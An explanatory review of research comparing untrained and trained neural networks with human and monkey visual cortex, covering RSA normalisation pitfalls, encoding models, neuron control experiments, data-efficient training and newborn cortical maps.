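The April study, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, used a small convolutional network with 32, 64 and 128 channels in its three convolutional layers. Leutenegger trained copies of it on 8,000 photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten categories. The copy trained by back-propagation classified 75% of new photographs correctly, while the untrained copy classified 10% correctly, the same as guessing.

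The brain data came from the THINGS collection, which includes fMRI recordings of three people viewing photographs of objects. Leutenegger selected 720 photographs, each of a different kind of object, and fed them to the networks at 224 × 224 pixels. He averaged each first-layer channel over the whole image and used RSA to compare the result with V1. In the current version of the study, the untrained network scored 0.053 and the trained one 0.022. Networks trained by three other learning rules, which researchers consider more plausible for a brain than back-propagation, scored between 0.009 and 0.027. He concluded that architecture contributed more than the learning rule to the match with early visual cortex.

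*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) reported in May that a single pass through the training images removed between 25% and 90% of a network's V1 alignment, and that back-propagation removed the most. Leutenegger corrected the results in August because a software error had made two of the more brain-like learning rules appear to remove almost none. With the error fixed, one of them lowered V1 alignment more than back-propagation did.

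All of these scores are very low. A correlation of 0.053 accounts for about 0.3% of the variance. Noise is part of the reason, since each person saw each of the 720 photographs only once. One person's table of dissimilarities correlated at 0.051, on average, with the combined table of the other two. Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, also found that the average brightness of each photograph scored 0.054 on its own, so a model with no information about edges, textures or shapes could match the untrained network.

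### The effect of image size

The same August study tested the networks on the photographs at six sizes. At 32 pixels, the size of the training images, the untrained and trained networks tied, at 0.045 and 0.046. As the photographs got larger, the untrained network's score rose to 0.053 and the trained network's fell to 0.023.

Leutenegger tested four explanations for the effect, and none accounted for it. One was that filters learned on small images work poorly on large ones, since a 3 × 3 filter spans about 9% of the width of a 32-pixel image but only 1.3% of a 224-pixel one. But a ResNet-50 and a transformer, both trained on 224-pixel images, also matched V1 best at low resolution. In another test, he shrank the photographs to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, so that the large versions contained no extra detail. The untrained network still led by 0.035, compared with 0.030 for the normal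 photographs.

### Twenty-eight ways to run one comparison

In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, published in November, Leutenegger repeated the comparison with different choices at three steps. He could leave each network channel unchanged, subtract its average over the images, divide it by its spread, or do both. He also had three ways to measure the difference between two response patterns and three ways to treat the voxels. Of the 36 possible combinations, 28 are distinct. The others are duplicates because one of the measures, Euclidean distance, does not change when the same pattern is subtracted from both responses.

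He resampled the photographs to calculate a 95% interval for the difference, and counted a network as ahead if the interval excluded zero. He later ran the same analyses on the NSD.

| Brain data | Untrained ahead | Trained ahead | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| NSD, standard normalisation | 0 | 13 | 15 |
| NSD, no normalisation | 1 | 10 | 17 |

The analyses use the same images and people, so they are not independent, but they do show that the April result depended on an uncommon combination of choices. In THINGS, the five analyses that favoured the untrained network were the original one and four that used Euclidean distance. When Leutenegger kept the original method but standardised the channels (subtracting each one's average and dividing by its spread), the trained network led by 0.011. Standardising also nearly eliminated the effect of image size, as the untrained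 network's lead grew by only 0.002 between 32 and 224 pixels, compared with 0.031 before.

### How a shared response profile creates the lead

Some voxels respond more strongly than others to almost every image. Each response pattern therefore combines a profile shared by all images with a part specific to one image. The original analysis defined the difference between two patterns as one minus their correlation across voxels, and the shared profile can dominate this measure.

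Suppose the image-specific parts all have length 12 and are unrelated, so that all the images would be equally different in a fair comparison. The shared part has length 16 for images that drive V1 strongly and 9 for images that drive it weakly. If the shared and specific parts are at right angles, a strong pattern has length √(16² + 12²) = 20 and a weak one √(9² + 12²) = 15. Their correlations with the shared profile are 16/20 = 0.8 and 9/15 = 0.6, and the correlation between any two patterns is the product of these values.

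| Pair of images | Difference with the profile left in | Difference after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 | 0.92 |
| One strong, one weak | 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52 | 1.08 |
| Both weak | 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 | 0.92 |

With the profile left in, the differences depend entirely on how strongly V1 responds to each image. Centring subtracts each voxel's average over all images. If half the images evoke strong responses and half evoke weak ones, centring removes a shared part of length 12.5 and leaves a part of length 3.5 in one direction or the other. The differences are then nearly equal, as they should be.

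A network's channels also have different average outputs, so its table of dissimilarities can have the same problem. In the NSD without normalisation, the untrained network's table correlated at 0.56 with a table based only on the strength of its response to each image, compared with 0.21 for the trained network. The correlation for V1's table was 0.88. Both networks predicted the strength of V1's response to each image about equally well, with correlations of 0.189 and 0.187. The untrained network scored higher because its table, like V1's, reflected response strength more than the trained network's did.

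Leutenegger had tried to normalise the THINGS data by standardising each voxel over all 9,840 trials from the 12 scanning sessions. But each person had seen all 720 photographs in a single session, so that session's average profile remained in the data. Removing it reduced the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. In the NSD, the test images were shown over 30 sessions, so standardising over the whole experiment worked as intended.

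The untrained network's lead over the trained one was as follows for each kind of normalisation, using single showings of each image.

| Normalisation of voxels | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Over the whole experiment | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

The untrained network's lead of 0.116 is the best evidence for this explanation. Before downloading the unnormalised NSD data, Leutenegger predicted that the untrained network would lead in them, and it did in all eight people. When he removed response strength from both the brain's table and the networks' tables, the lead became a deficit of 0.009.

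The evidence that normalisation created most of the original lead is strong, but Leutenegger's account of the rest of the THINGS results is incomplete. With Euclidean distance, which a shared profile cannot affect, the untrained network still led by 0.023 in all three people, though not in the NSD. He also designed many of the tests after seeing earlier results, and 24 of the 88 predictions he recorded in advance were wrong.

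He has since added notes to the earlier papers, saying that the April study's central result is not robust to these choices and neither is the May study's claim that training degrades V1 alignment.

### Encoding models on the same data

Encoding models avoid the problem of the shared profile. They fit a separate constant for each voxel, which absorbs the voxel's average response, and the score depends only on how the response varies from image to image.

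Before running the November analyses, Leutenegger wrote a plan to use ridge regression to compare the networks. He divided the first-layer maps into grids ranging from 1 × 1 to 8 × 8 cells, averaged each channel within each cell and fitted the averages to V1. The trained network scored higher at every grid size in both datasets, by 0.021 to 0.045 in THINGS and by 0.017 to 0.070 in the NSD. In the NSD this was true of every person.

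He also tested a very simple baseline, which consisted of the brightness and local contrast in each cell. With a 4 × 4 grid, it had 32 features, compared with 512 for each network. The encoding scores at V1 were:

| Features | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Trained network | 0.086 | 0.395 |
| Untrained network | 0.043 | 0.342 |

The baseline beat both networks at every grid size, and in THINGS it also beat the networks trained by the other learning rules. This shows that a network can achieve a respectable V1 score without capturing anything more complicated than brightness and contrast. It does not show that V1 responds only to those two properties, because with 515 images in the NSD analysis and 720 in THINGS, a regression can estimate 32 weights much more reliably than 512. In THINGS, adding the trained network's features to the baseline lowered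 the score from 0.106 to 0.090, even though the combined model had more information.

The baseline did worse than both networks in an object-selective region of the NSD participants' brains, so brightness and contrast are less likely to explain good scores in higher areas. The trained network scored higher than the untrained one in this region too, by 0.022.

The V1 gap of 0.054 with a 4 × 4 grid is much larger than the gap of about 0.01 that Farahat and Vinck found for VGG16 in human V1, also using the NSD. The two analyses used different networks and different numbers of images for fitting. The theory of encoding scores allows untrained features to contain the relevant information only in their weaker patterns. If they do, a regression would need more images to recover it, and Farahat and Vinck had thousands. Repeating Leutenegger's ridge analysis with increasing numbers of NSD images would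 test this explanation.

### What the reanalysis means for the Johns Hopkins result

*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* cites the Johns Hopkins study among reports that untrained networks can rival trained ones. The paper's main finding does not overturn that study, because Kazemian and colleagues used encoding models, which a shared response profile does not affect.

The networks also differ greatly in width. Leutenegger's had 32 channels in the layer he compared with V1, whereas the expansion model can have thousands in its last layer. He also tested six standard architectures, including AlexNet, but only at their ordinary widths and only with RSA. In the NSD with standard normalisation, trained AlexNet scored higher than an untrained copy by 0.018 in V1 and by 0.092 in the object-selective region. Neither comparison shows how a much wider untrained network would do. His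 papers also concentrate on human V1, while the most surprising Johns Hopkins result concerns monkey IT.

The brightness-and-contrast baseline challenges the Johns Hopkins result more in human early visual cortex, where the untrained networks came close to AlexNet. If a few dozen measurements of light and contrast did nearly as well on the same data, their closeness to AlexNet would be weak evidence about convolutional features. The comparison would be easy to run, since it needs only the original images and the same regression.

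### What a good encoding score shows

Leutenegger's encoding models ranked the networks consistently in V1, but a weak test can also produce a consistent ranking. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared networks built from convolution, attention and other components on monkey recordings, including the IT recordings that the Johns Hopkins team used. After training, the networks' scores had a standard deviation below 0.03. If networks with such different designs score almost the same, a high score is poor evidence that any one of them works like the brain.

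Networks with the same kernel always tie, and without a ridge penalty a tie is possible even when the kernels differ, provided there are more images than features. Suppose that each feature of network B is a mixture of the features of network A, so that X_B = X_A M, where M is a matrix with an inverse. For any weights w,

X_B w = X_A (Mw)

Any prediction that can be made from B can therefore also be made from A, and because M is invertible, the reverse is also true. The two networks have identical encoding scores for every neuron, even if only A's units respond exactly like neurons.

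Defenders of encoding models can point out that these fits still separate many networks. Storrs and colleagues found a large gap between trained and untrained networks in human IT after fitting. The Johns Hopkins networks lost much of their score without the ReLU. *System identification of neural systems* itself found that VOneNets, which have known properties of V1 neurons built in, predicted V1 significantly better than other networks. A linear fit can therefore detect at least some features that make a network more like the brain.

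Another reply is that encoding models test something narrower than whether a network works like the brain. Leutenegger notes that ridge regression and RSA are used to answer different questions, so the trained network's advantage under ridge regression does not by itself prove his original RSA ranking invalid. But the ranking became untenable as a claim about V1 once he had shown where it came from.

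Researchers can also make the linear fit less flexible. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) limits the number of network units that the regression may use for each neuron. To see why this helps, suppose network A has one unit that responds exactly like a certain neuron. Network B spreads the same information over 100 units, each an equal mixture of 100 independent signals. A regression on all of B's units can predict the neuron perfectly, but no single unit correlates with the neuron at more than 0.1 (1/√100). A regression limited to one unit therefore gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.1.

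Trained networks were generally easier to distinguish from untrained ones under such strict limits. This matters for the expansion model because its features are thousands of random mixtures, and its good score in monkey IT could depend on combining many of them. The principal components control does not rule this out, because each component combines many channels. Scoring the expansion model and AlexNet with 1, 10 and 100 units per recording site would show whether the two remain nearly tied.

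*Only Brains Align with Brains* compares patterns of alignment across many brain regions, instead of judging a model by its score in one. V1, for example, aligns closely with some regions and weakly with others, and a good model of V1 should reproduce that pattern. For V1, patterns derived from brain data agreed with one another at 0.91 with RSA and 0.79 with linear prediction. As the title indicates, models did not reproduce the brain's patterns as well as other brains did. This test is harder to pass with many general-purpose features, which might predict many regions fairly well without reproducing the differences between them.

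Choosing more informative images can help too. Two models may make the same predictions for nearly all ordinary photographs but disagree on a few unusual ones, and researchers could find out which model is wrong by recording the brain's responses to those few. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who worked on the comparison of nine networks in human IT, discusses provoking such disagreements deliberately.

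### Predicting neurons and controlling them

In the Kempner Institute experiment of October 2026, Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and colleagues fitted encoding models to neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. They then used each model to generate a series of images predicted to make a neuron fire at 11 different rates, some far outside the range it had shown in response to ordinary images. They showed the images to the monkeys and measured how closely the neurons' firing matched the predictions.

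Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, explains that the test was needed because an encoding model can predict a neuron's responses almost as well as the noise allows by exploiting a coincidence in the images. If the animals in the photographs usually appear against grass, for example, a model that detects grass will seem to predict a neuron that responds to animals. The group used feature accentuation, in which the encoding model changes a starting image to strengthen or weaken the features it relies on. A model that relies on grass would add more grass, and the neuron would not respond.

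An earlier abstract from the project, *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compares a standard ResNet-50 with a robust version, trained to resist small, misleading changes to an image. Their encoding models explained nearly identical shares of the variance in IT responses to natural images. The researchers then produced synthetic images with each model and showed them to the same monkey the next day. The robust version's images changed the neurons' firing precisely and in the predicted direction, and the two versions differed dramatically in how well their images controlled the firing.

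According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, models that failed to control neurons tended to add fine, high-frequency detail to images, which had less effect on the neurons. Surprisingly, some of these models could still predict which images made by other models would control the neurons.

The abstract explains the results with a simple linear regression, and a small example shows how such an explanation can work. Suppose that a neuron's response equals x₁, a coarse feature that varies widely in natural images, with a standard deviation of 10. A second feature, x₂, measures fine detail and hardly varies, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An encoding model has the wrong weights and predicts

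ŷ = x₁ + 3x₂

On natural images, this model's predictions correlate with the neuron's response at more than 0.999, because x₂ is almost constant. The smallest image change that the model predicts will raise the response by 10 is to increase x₁ by 1 and x₂ by 3, since 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. The neuron's response does not depend on x₂, so it rises by only 1. The change in x₂, the fine detail, is 30 standard deviations, far outside anything in the natural images.

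An image made using a second model with the correct weights, ŷ = x₁, would raise x₁ by 10, and the neuron would respond as predicted. The first model would also predict an increase of 10 for that image, so it can correctly predict the response to a good image made with another model even though it can't be used to make one.

Untrained networks may do badly on this test. Their random filters were never adjusted to ignore fine detail, and a regression on thousands of features can give weight to many directions along which natural images barely vary. The ridge penalty and the smoothing from pooling might reduce the problem. Showing that images designed with the expansion model could drive IT neurons to chosen firing rates would be much stronger evidence for the Johns Hopkins claim than the model's near-tie with AlexNet at prediction.

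### Prediction and understanding

Neuroscientists now disagree about whether prediction is a good goal. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (11 November 2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on foundation models of the brain, large networks trained on vast amounts of brain data. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink were among the organisations that released or began building such models in 2026.

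On the same day, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether understanding the brain requires modelling the body. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) had already asked whether foundation models would transform brain science by helping to explain the brain as well as predict its activity.

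*Can AI do neuroscience without understanding*, an essay in the same magazine, The Transmitter, illustrates the difference with two well-known successes. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described a neuron's electrical spike with four variables. Their equations predicted the spike's shape and explained it by a fast flow of sodium into the cell and a slower flow of potassium out. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts protein structures with extraordinary accuracy but gives people no comparable explanation to reason with. The essay argues that neuroscience is also heading toward prediction without explanation.

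The expansion model has features of both kinds of model. A few lines of code can describe its design completely, which makes it closer to the Hodgkin-Huxley model than to a foundation model, but most of its random filters have no simple description. The controls contribute more to understanding than the model's score does, because they show what its predictions depend on.

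## Training experiments: what a small amount of learning adds

The Johns Hopkins study did not measure training speed or cost, so it could not test Bonner's suggestion in the release that the right blueprint would dramatically accelerate learning. Testing it requires training networks that start from different blueprints and comparing how quickly they improve. Bonner's laboratory has published experiments of this kind, and computer scientists have run related ones on transformers. The results support a limited version of the claim. Convolution reduces the number of images a network needs, but mainly when images are scarce, and some of the largest gains come from better starting weights without any change to the architecture.

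### Which weights need learning

An ordinary convolutional filter combines neighbouring image positions and channels in a single step. A network can separate these operations by first applying small filters to each channel on its own (spatial mixing), then computing each output channel as a weighted sum of the results at the same position (channel mixing).

Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, used this separation to find out which step needs learning. They left one step's weights at their random starting values and trained only the other. Networks that learned only channel mixing classified photographs nearly as well as fully trained ones, both on small images and on ImageNet, and the gap closed as the researchers widened the networks. Networks that learned only spatial filters did far worse.

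The random filters had to differ from one another. Accuracy dropped sharply when every channel received the same nine filters, and it collapsed when the filters passed each pixel on unchanged, which left the network with no spatial mixing.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Initialization for Vision Transformers*, offer an explanation. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, so weighted sums of nine independent random filters can reproduce any other 3 × 3 filter. Channels also overlap heavily, so a layer's D channels may be mixtures of only k underlying maps. Channel mixing can then imitate any set of learned spatial filters if, roughly,

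D ≥ kf²

where f is the width of the filter in pixels. With 20 underlying maps and 3 × 3 filters, the layer needs 20 × 9 = 180 channels. A layer of 512 channels has more than enough, while a layer of 64 does not. The proof leaves out the nonlinear function, so it is only a guide to real networks, but it suggests why random filters work better in wide layers. The expansion model is a more extreme case, since its channel mixing is random too and the only learned combination is the final map to the brain data.

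Bonner's laboratory had already tried something similar on brain data. In *Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex*, Passi, Kazemian and Bonner (2024) fixed the spatial filters in advance and trained only the channel mixing. They reported that this network rivalled a conventionally trained one in explaining how human visual cortex responds to natural scenes.

### Learning from principal components

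In May 2026, Passi and colleagues set the channel-mixing weights without labels or back-propagation. They drew on *efficient coding*, the theory that the visual system represents natural images as economically as its biology allows. In the version they adopted, the system devotes most of its resources to the features that vary most. Their procedure sets these weights one layer at a time in an 11-layer network.

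1. Apply nine fixed filters to every incoming channel. Eight are wavelets, small striped patterns at different orientations, and the ninth blurs the image.
2. Keep only the strength of each wavelet response. A wavelet produces two numbers, a and b, and the network keeps √(a² + b²). The pairs (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both give 5, so swapping light and dark makes no difference.
3. Standardise the resulting channels and average each one over the whole image. Each training image now has one list of numbers.
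4. Find the principal components of these lists and keep the strongest ones.
5. Use the components as the layer's channel-mixing weights, apply them at every position of the image, and pass the result to the next layer.

Suppose a layer has two channels after step 3 and four images have the values (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The variance is 9 along the direction (1, 1) and 1 along the direction (1, −1). If the layer keeps only one component, it keeps (1, 1), which amounts to adding the two channels and preserves 90% of the variance. The third and fourth images both get a value of zero, so later layers can't tell them apart. If one showed a cat and the other a dog, the procedure would discard the difference, because it has no labels to indicate which differences matter.

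Each layer needs only its own inputs, so no error signal has to travel back through the network. Judging by its channel numbers, the network has about 12 million mixing weights, roughly a fifth of the total in AlexNet, so it isn't especially small. The procedure saves effort mainly by calculating the weights directly instead of adjusting them over many passes through the images.

### Can people recognise the features?

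Passi and colleagues tested whether the last layer's channels responded to anything people could recognise. They ran a million photographs through the network and, for each of the 50 channels with the highest variance, found the 48 photographs that produced the highest values and the 48 that produced the lowest. Participants saw 24 photographs from one extreme and chose which of two further groups matched them. One group came from the same extreme and the other from the opposite one, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

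| Network | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Supervised, one million images | 96% |
| Principal components in every layer, 10,000 images | 87% |
| Untrained | 68% |
| Principal components in the last layer only | 60% |

With 10,000 unlabelled images, the procedure achieved about four fifths of the supervised network's advantage over guessing. Between 33 and 38 people took part for each network, and they responded faster to channels with higher variance, although the correlation was moderate (0.37).

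The result in the last row suggests that people would not find the components of a random network especially meaningful. In the Johns Hopkins control, the components of a wide random layer preserved most of the encoding score, but this doesn't show that they corresponded to recognisable features. Such features appeared when each layer had learned from the one before.

Matching the photographs doesn't necessarily require recognising objects, because colour is enough if one group is mostly green and the other mostly grey. The 87% therefore shows that the channels sort photographs in ways people can see, but it doesn't show that the network has learned categories.

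### Brain scores after 1,000 images

To test brain alignment after a small amount of training, Passi and colleagues used one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They compared four versions of the network: untrained, trained with principal components only, trained with labels only, and a *hybrid* trained with principal components and then labels. They then fitted encoding models to the NSD.

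In the higher ventral areas, principal components alone raised the encoding score well above the untrained network's. The hybrid scored even higher from the sixth layer onwards. It also clearly outperformed the network trained only with labels across visual cortex, especially in the later layers.

With 10,000 photographs, the hybrid and the label-only network had similar scores. The principal component stage therefore helped only when labelled images were very scarce. It also seems to gain little from more than 10,000 images, since networks trained this way on 50,000 or 100,000 predicted brain responses about as well.

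Principal components probably have the advantage at 1,000 images because supervised training has only one example of each category and can easily memorise it. Principal components depend on how features vary together across all the images, and 1,000 images are enough to estimate this roughly.

The figure of 1,000 images leaves out the roughly 9,000 others used to fit each encoding model. The comparison with the untrained network is also weak evidence about the expansion model, because the untrained network had fixed wavelets and only 256 channels in its last layer, whereas the Johns Hopkins networks had random filters and could have thousands. Scoring both on the same voxels would show how much of learning's benefit a very wide random layer can provide.

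### Learning categories faster

The expansion model classified scenes poorly, so to be a useful blueprint, its architecture would have to help a network learn categories quickly. Passi and colleagues tested learning speed in their wavelet network, using a smaller collection of ImageNet photographs. The hybrid version, which included a principal component stage, needed fewer image presentations than the network trained only on labels to reach the same accuracy, even counting the images used in that stage.

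Two control experiments help explain the faster learning. When the researchers shuffled the weights produced by the principal component stage, the advantage disappeared, so it depended on how the weights were arranged and not just on their sizes. When they trained the wavelet network and ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network, with labels from random starting weights, the two learned at about the same rate. The improvement therefore came from the learned starting weights, not from the oriented filters built into the wavelet network.

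This matters for Bonner's claim because "blueprint" can mean either a network's wiring or its starting weights. The Johns Hopkins study varied the wiring and left the weights random. In the later experiment, the wiring stayed the same and better starting weights sped up learning.

Passi and colleagues then froze up to five of the 11 layers and trained the rest with labels. Freezing reduced accuracy only slightly when those layers had gone through the principal component stage, but considerably when their channel mixing was random. This agrees with the results of Cazenavette and colleagues, whose networks worked with random spatial filters but not with random channel mixing.

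An earlier version of the work, *Rapid unsupervised alignment with the natural image manifold* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2025), also tracked brain alignment during training. Accuracy and encoding scores rose faster after a principal component stage with 100,000 images, and both remained high when the first half of the layers was frozen.

The 2026 study also varied both the number of categories and the number of images per category from 10 to 100. The hybrid did better in every combination, including the smallest, which had 100 images in total. Its lead shrank as the number of categories grew. These experiments are good evidence that a first stage needing little or no training can reduce the need for labelled images. However, they measured learning by the number of images shown, not by computing time or energy.

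### Training on eight broad classes

Supervised networks usually learn to distinguish 1,000 categories, far more than an infant learns to name. Mehta and Bonner tested how many classes a network needs to learn to become aligned with the brain. They took a trained network, such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and found the principal components of its responses to ImageNet photographs. They then split the photographs at the median of each component. Each combination of above and below the median is one class, so three components give 2³ = 8 classes.

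Next, they trained networks from random weights to predict these classes. A label with eight possible values carries at most three bits of information, compared with about ten for a label with 1,000. The main network resembled AlexNet, and they varied only the number of classes.

Under RSA, networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network in both macaque IT and the higher ventral areas of the human brain. With encoding models, which the researchers fitted only to the human data, networks trained on eight classes came close to the 1,000-class network's score, and those trained on 32 matched it. ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer gave similar RSA results for human cortex, so the benefit of broad classes does not depend on a traditional convolutional design.

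The effect of training depended heavily on the choice of classes. When Mehta and Bonner split the images into classes using the principal components of the raw pixels, the classes mostly reflected colour, brightness and coarse layout. Networks trained on these classes scored below the untrained network in the higher areas. Training can therefore reduce an architecture's initial alignment if the network learns the wrong features from the task.

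The number of classes needed depended on how they were defined. Eight handmade classes, which combined natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, were enough to match the 1,000-class score in human cortex. With classes taken from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, the network exceeded that score only when it had 57 classes.

In early visual cortex, training made little difference. The untrained network had the highest score in macaque V1, and in humans the networks trained on 1,000 classes or on classes from AlexNet and CLIP scored close to the untrained one. The human result also holds for encoding models, so it is fairly secure. The macaque ranking comes only from RSA. Mehta and Bonner measured differences between response patterns by correlation, without first subtracting each recording site's average over the images. Leutenegger found that this kind of measure can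 favour an untrained network when all images share a response profile, so the untrained network's lead in V1 needs checking with an encoding model.

### How much data do broad classes save?

Mehta and Bonner also trained networks on 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the usual training set. When trained on broad classes from CLIP, these networks matched human judgments of object similarity better than a 1,000-class network trained on about a million photographs. The result is about people's judgments, not their brain responses.

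The reduction in training images is also smaller than it looks. The new network needed few images only because its labels contain knowledge that CLIP acquired from its own, much larger training set. The researchers also used all 1.26 million ImageNet photographs to compute the components and medians. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that the number of bits in a label does not limit the knowledge that went into choosing it.

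The handmade classes mostly avoid this problem because they don't depend on another vision network's features. However, the networks that learned them trained on the full set of photographs, so those results show that a network can become aligned with the brain using very simple labels, but not that it can do so using few images.

### Convolution when images are scarce

Comparisons between convolutional networks and transformers test the wiring more directly. In the best-known early example, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the vision transformer and trained both kinds of network on random subsets of a collection of 303 million photographs. With 9 million images, a convolutional network called ResNet-50 did much better than a transformer that used a similar amount of computation, but the transformer did better with 90 million or more.

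Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that built-in assumptions about images help on smaller datasets, but that with enough data a network does as well or better by learning the relevant patterns. Some parts of their transformer learned to attend mainly to nearby patches, much as a convolutional network does by design, while others attended to most of the image even in the first layers.

Convolution still has an advantage when there is little training data. *IBiT* (2025) describes convolutional networks as still the dominant choice in specialised fields where datasets are small and networks can't first be trained on a large general dataset. It adds learned masks to a transformer to make its attention behave more like convolution, and this significantly improved accuracy on small datasets.

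Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments come closest to testing Bonner's claim for brain alignment. ResNets started ahead of transformers but lost their lead as training increased. CORnet-S, a convolutional network with recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into it, did especially well when trained on few images, but its lead also faded. A better architecture therefore helped a network reach a given alignment score with less training but didn't raise the score it eventually reached.

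The training task partly explained why the transformers' alignment rose slowly at first. A small transformer needed significantly more training steps to reach a given alignment when it learned from labels than from unlabelled images, while ResNet-50 improved at a similar rate with either. The choice of images also mattered, since training on handwritten digits hardly raised alignment. Comparing architectures under a single training method can therefore exaggerate how much the architecture contributes.

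### Giving a transformer a convolutional start

Zheng and colleagues tried to give a transformer the benefits of convolution without changing its architecture. They set its starting weights so that each part of the attention mechanism initially attended to one neighbouring patch, as a very simple 3 × 3 filter would. Training could then change these weights freely. They compared these starting weights with the usual random ones and with *mimetic* weights, which imitate the attention patterns of trained transformers. The accuracies below are for their smallest transformer.

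| Dataset | Training images | Random start | Mimetic start | Convolution-like start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | about 5,000 | 26.6% | 47.6% | 50.8% |
| Flowers | about 5,000 | 64.6% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | about 50,000 | 71.7% | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| ImageNet | over 1 million | 72.7% | 72.9% | 72.8% |

Convolution-like starting weights nearly doubled accuracy on Pets but made almost no difference on ImageNet. In the main comparison, larger transformers gained 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points on ImageNet. One would expect this pattern if the starting weights supply information that a network can otherwise learn from a large dataset.

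Convolution may not explain all of the improvement on Pets, because the mimetic start provided 21 of the 24 points. Mimetic weights make each patch attend mostly to itself, which is also a kind of locality but doesn't reproduce convolutional filters. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) found that training didn't preserve either starting pattern well. It reported higher accuracy on three image datasets with a different scheme that kept its initial pattern more closely.

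Starting weights learned on a non-visual task can improve a vision network. Shinnick, Internò and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Core*, trained a small network to fill in missing symbols in sequences of nested brackets, such as ([]){}, and copied its weights into a larger vision transformer. After training on ImageNet, the transformer classified 79.8% of photographs correctly, compared with 77.6% from a random start and 79.5% from a mimetic one. The 0.3-point difference between the bracket-trained and mimetic starts is well within the variation among the three runs of each.

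Bracket sequences contain no edges, textures or objects, so the benefit can't come from a match between the starting weights and natural images. Shinnick and colleagues trace much of it to keeping the values of a few patches from becoming abnormally large. Starting weights can help a network learn better by making training smoother, even if they don't resemble anything in visual cortex.

The ImageNet gains also depend on the training recipe. Shinnick and colleagues found that mimetic weights improved accuracy by 1.9 points, while Zheng and colleagues found that they reduced it by 0.7 points, although both used a transformer of about the same size. A gain of one or two points under one recipe is therefore weak evidence for a general advantage.

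### Speed and cost

An architecture that learns from fewer images doesn't always take less computation to train, because it may need more computation for each image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that when data were plentiful, transformers, which have weaker built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks, needed only about a quarter to half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same performance. Their largest transformer took 2,500 core-days on Google's training chips, compared with 9,900 for a leading convolutional network that it outperformed on most tests. They caution that differences in training methods could also affect this comparison, but transformers also did better in their more controlled experiments.

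They also tried feeding the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. The combination did slightly better than a transformer alone when computing power was limited, but the difference vanished for larger models. This makes it doubtful that a convolutional design would greatly reduce the cost of the largest AI systems, on which companies spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that Bonner mentions.

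Better starting weights can save some training at ImageNet scale. In *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026), a transformer with specially chosen starting weights reached the usual final accuracy about 25% faster. That saving is useful but modest, and transformers did badly without training in the Johns Hopkins study.

Bonner's claim is more plausible where labelled images are rare or expensive, as in some medical imaging. The experiments with 1,000 images or fewer suggest that a good starting point can make a large difference in such cases. Researchers could test the Johns Hopkins architecture itself by training the expansion model and an equally wide transformer on increasing numbers of images, and measuring the computation each needs to reach the same accuracy and encoding score.

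## Newborn and visually deprived brains

Bonner has suggested that evolution may have converged on the kind of design that did well in the Johns Hopkins experiment. The resemblance between convolutional networks and the visual cortex is weak evidence for this, because engineers took part of the design from studies of the cortex. Finding the design's main features in the cortex before an animal had seen much would be better evidence. Researchers can look for those features in newborns, and can study animals deprived of one kind of visual experience to learn what that experience normally adds.

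### Maps in the newborn cortex

In adult primates, each visual area contains a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. Arcaro and Livingstone looked for these maps in two macaques, aged 10 and 18 days (*A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, 2017).

At that age, film clips produced almost no fMRI response in the cortex outside V1, so the usual mapping methods could not work. Instead, the researchers scanned the monkeys while they slept or sat quietly in the dark, and measured which parts of the cortex had activity that rose and fell together. They compared the results with conventional maps made when the same monkeys were more than 18 months old.

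The newborn cortex already had much of the adult layout. Across 16 visual areas, activity correlated most strongly between matching areas in the two hemispheres, which suggests that the areas were already distinct. The areas also fell into ventral and dorsal groups. The researchers used each cortical point's correlation with V1 to estimate the distance from the centre of gaze that it represented. These estimates differed from the later maps by only 2.2° on average.

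Ten days of seeing probably did not create this layout. Arcaro and Livingstone point out that axons, the fibres connecting neurons, grow by 0.4 to 1.4 mm a day, or at most 14 mm in ten days, so the wiring must have begun before birth. Two animals are a small sample, but related evidence comes from humans. *White matter connections of human ventral temporal cortex* (Kubota, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, from birth, the long-distance connections of this part of the ventral stream are organised by both distance from the centre of gaze and the categories that its regions will prefer.

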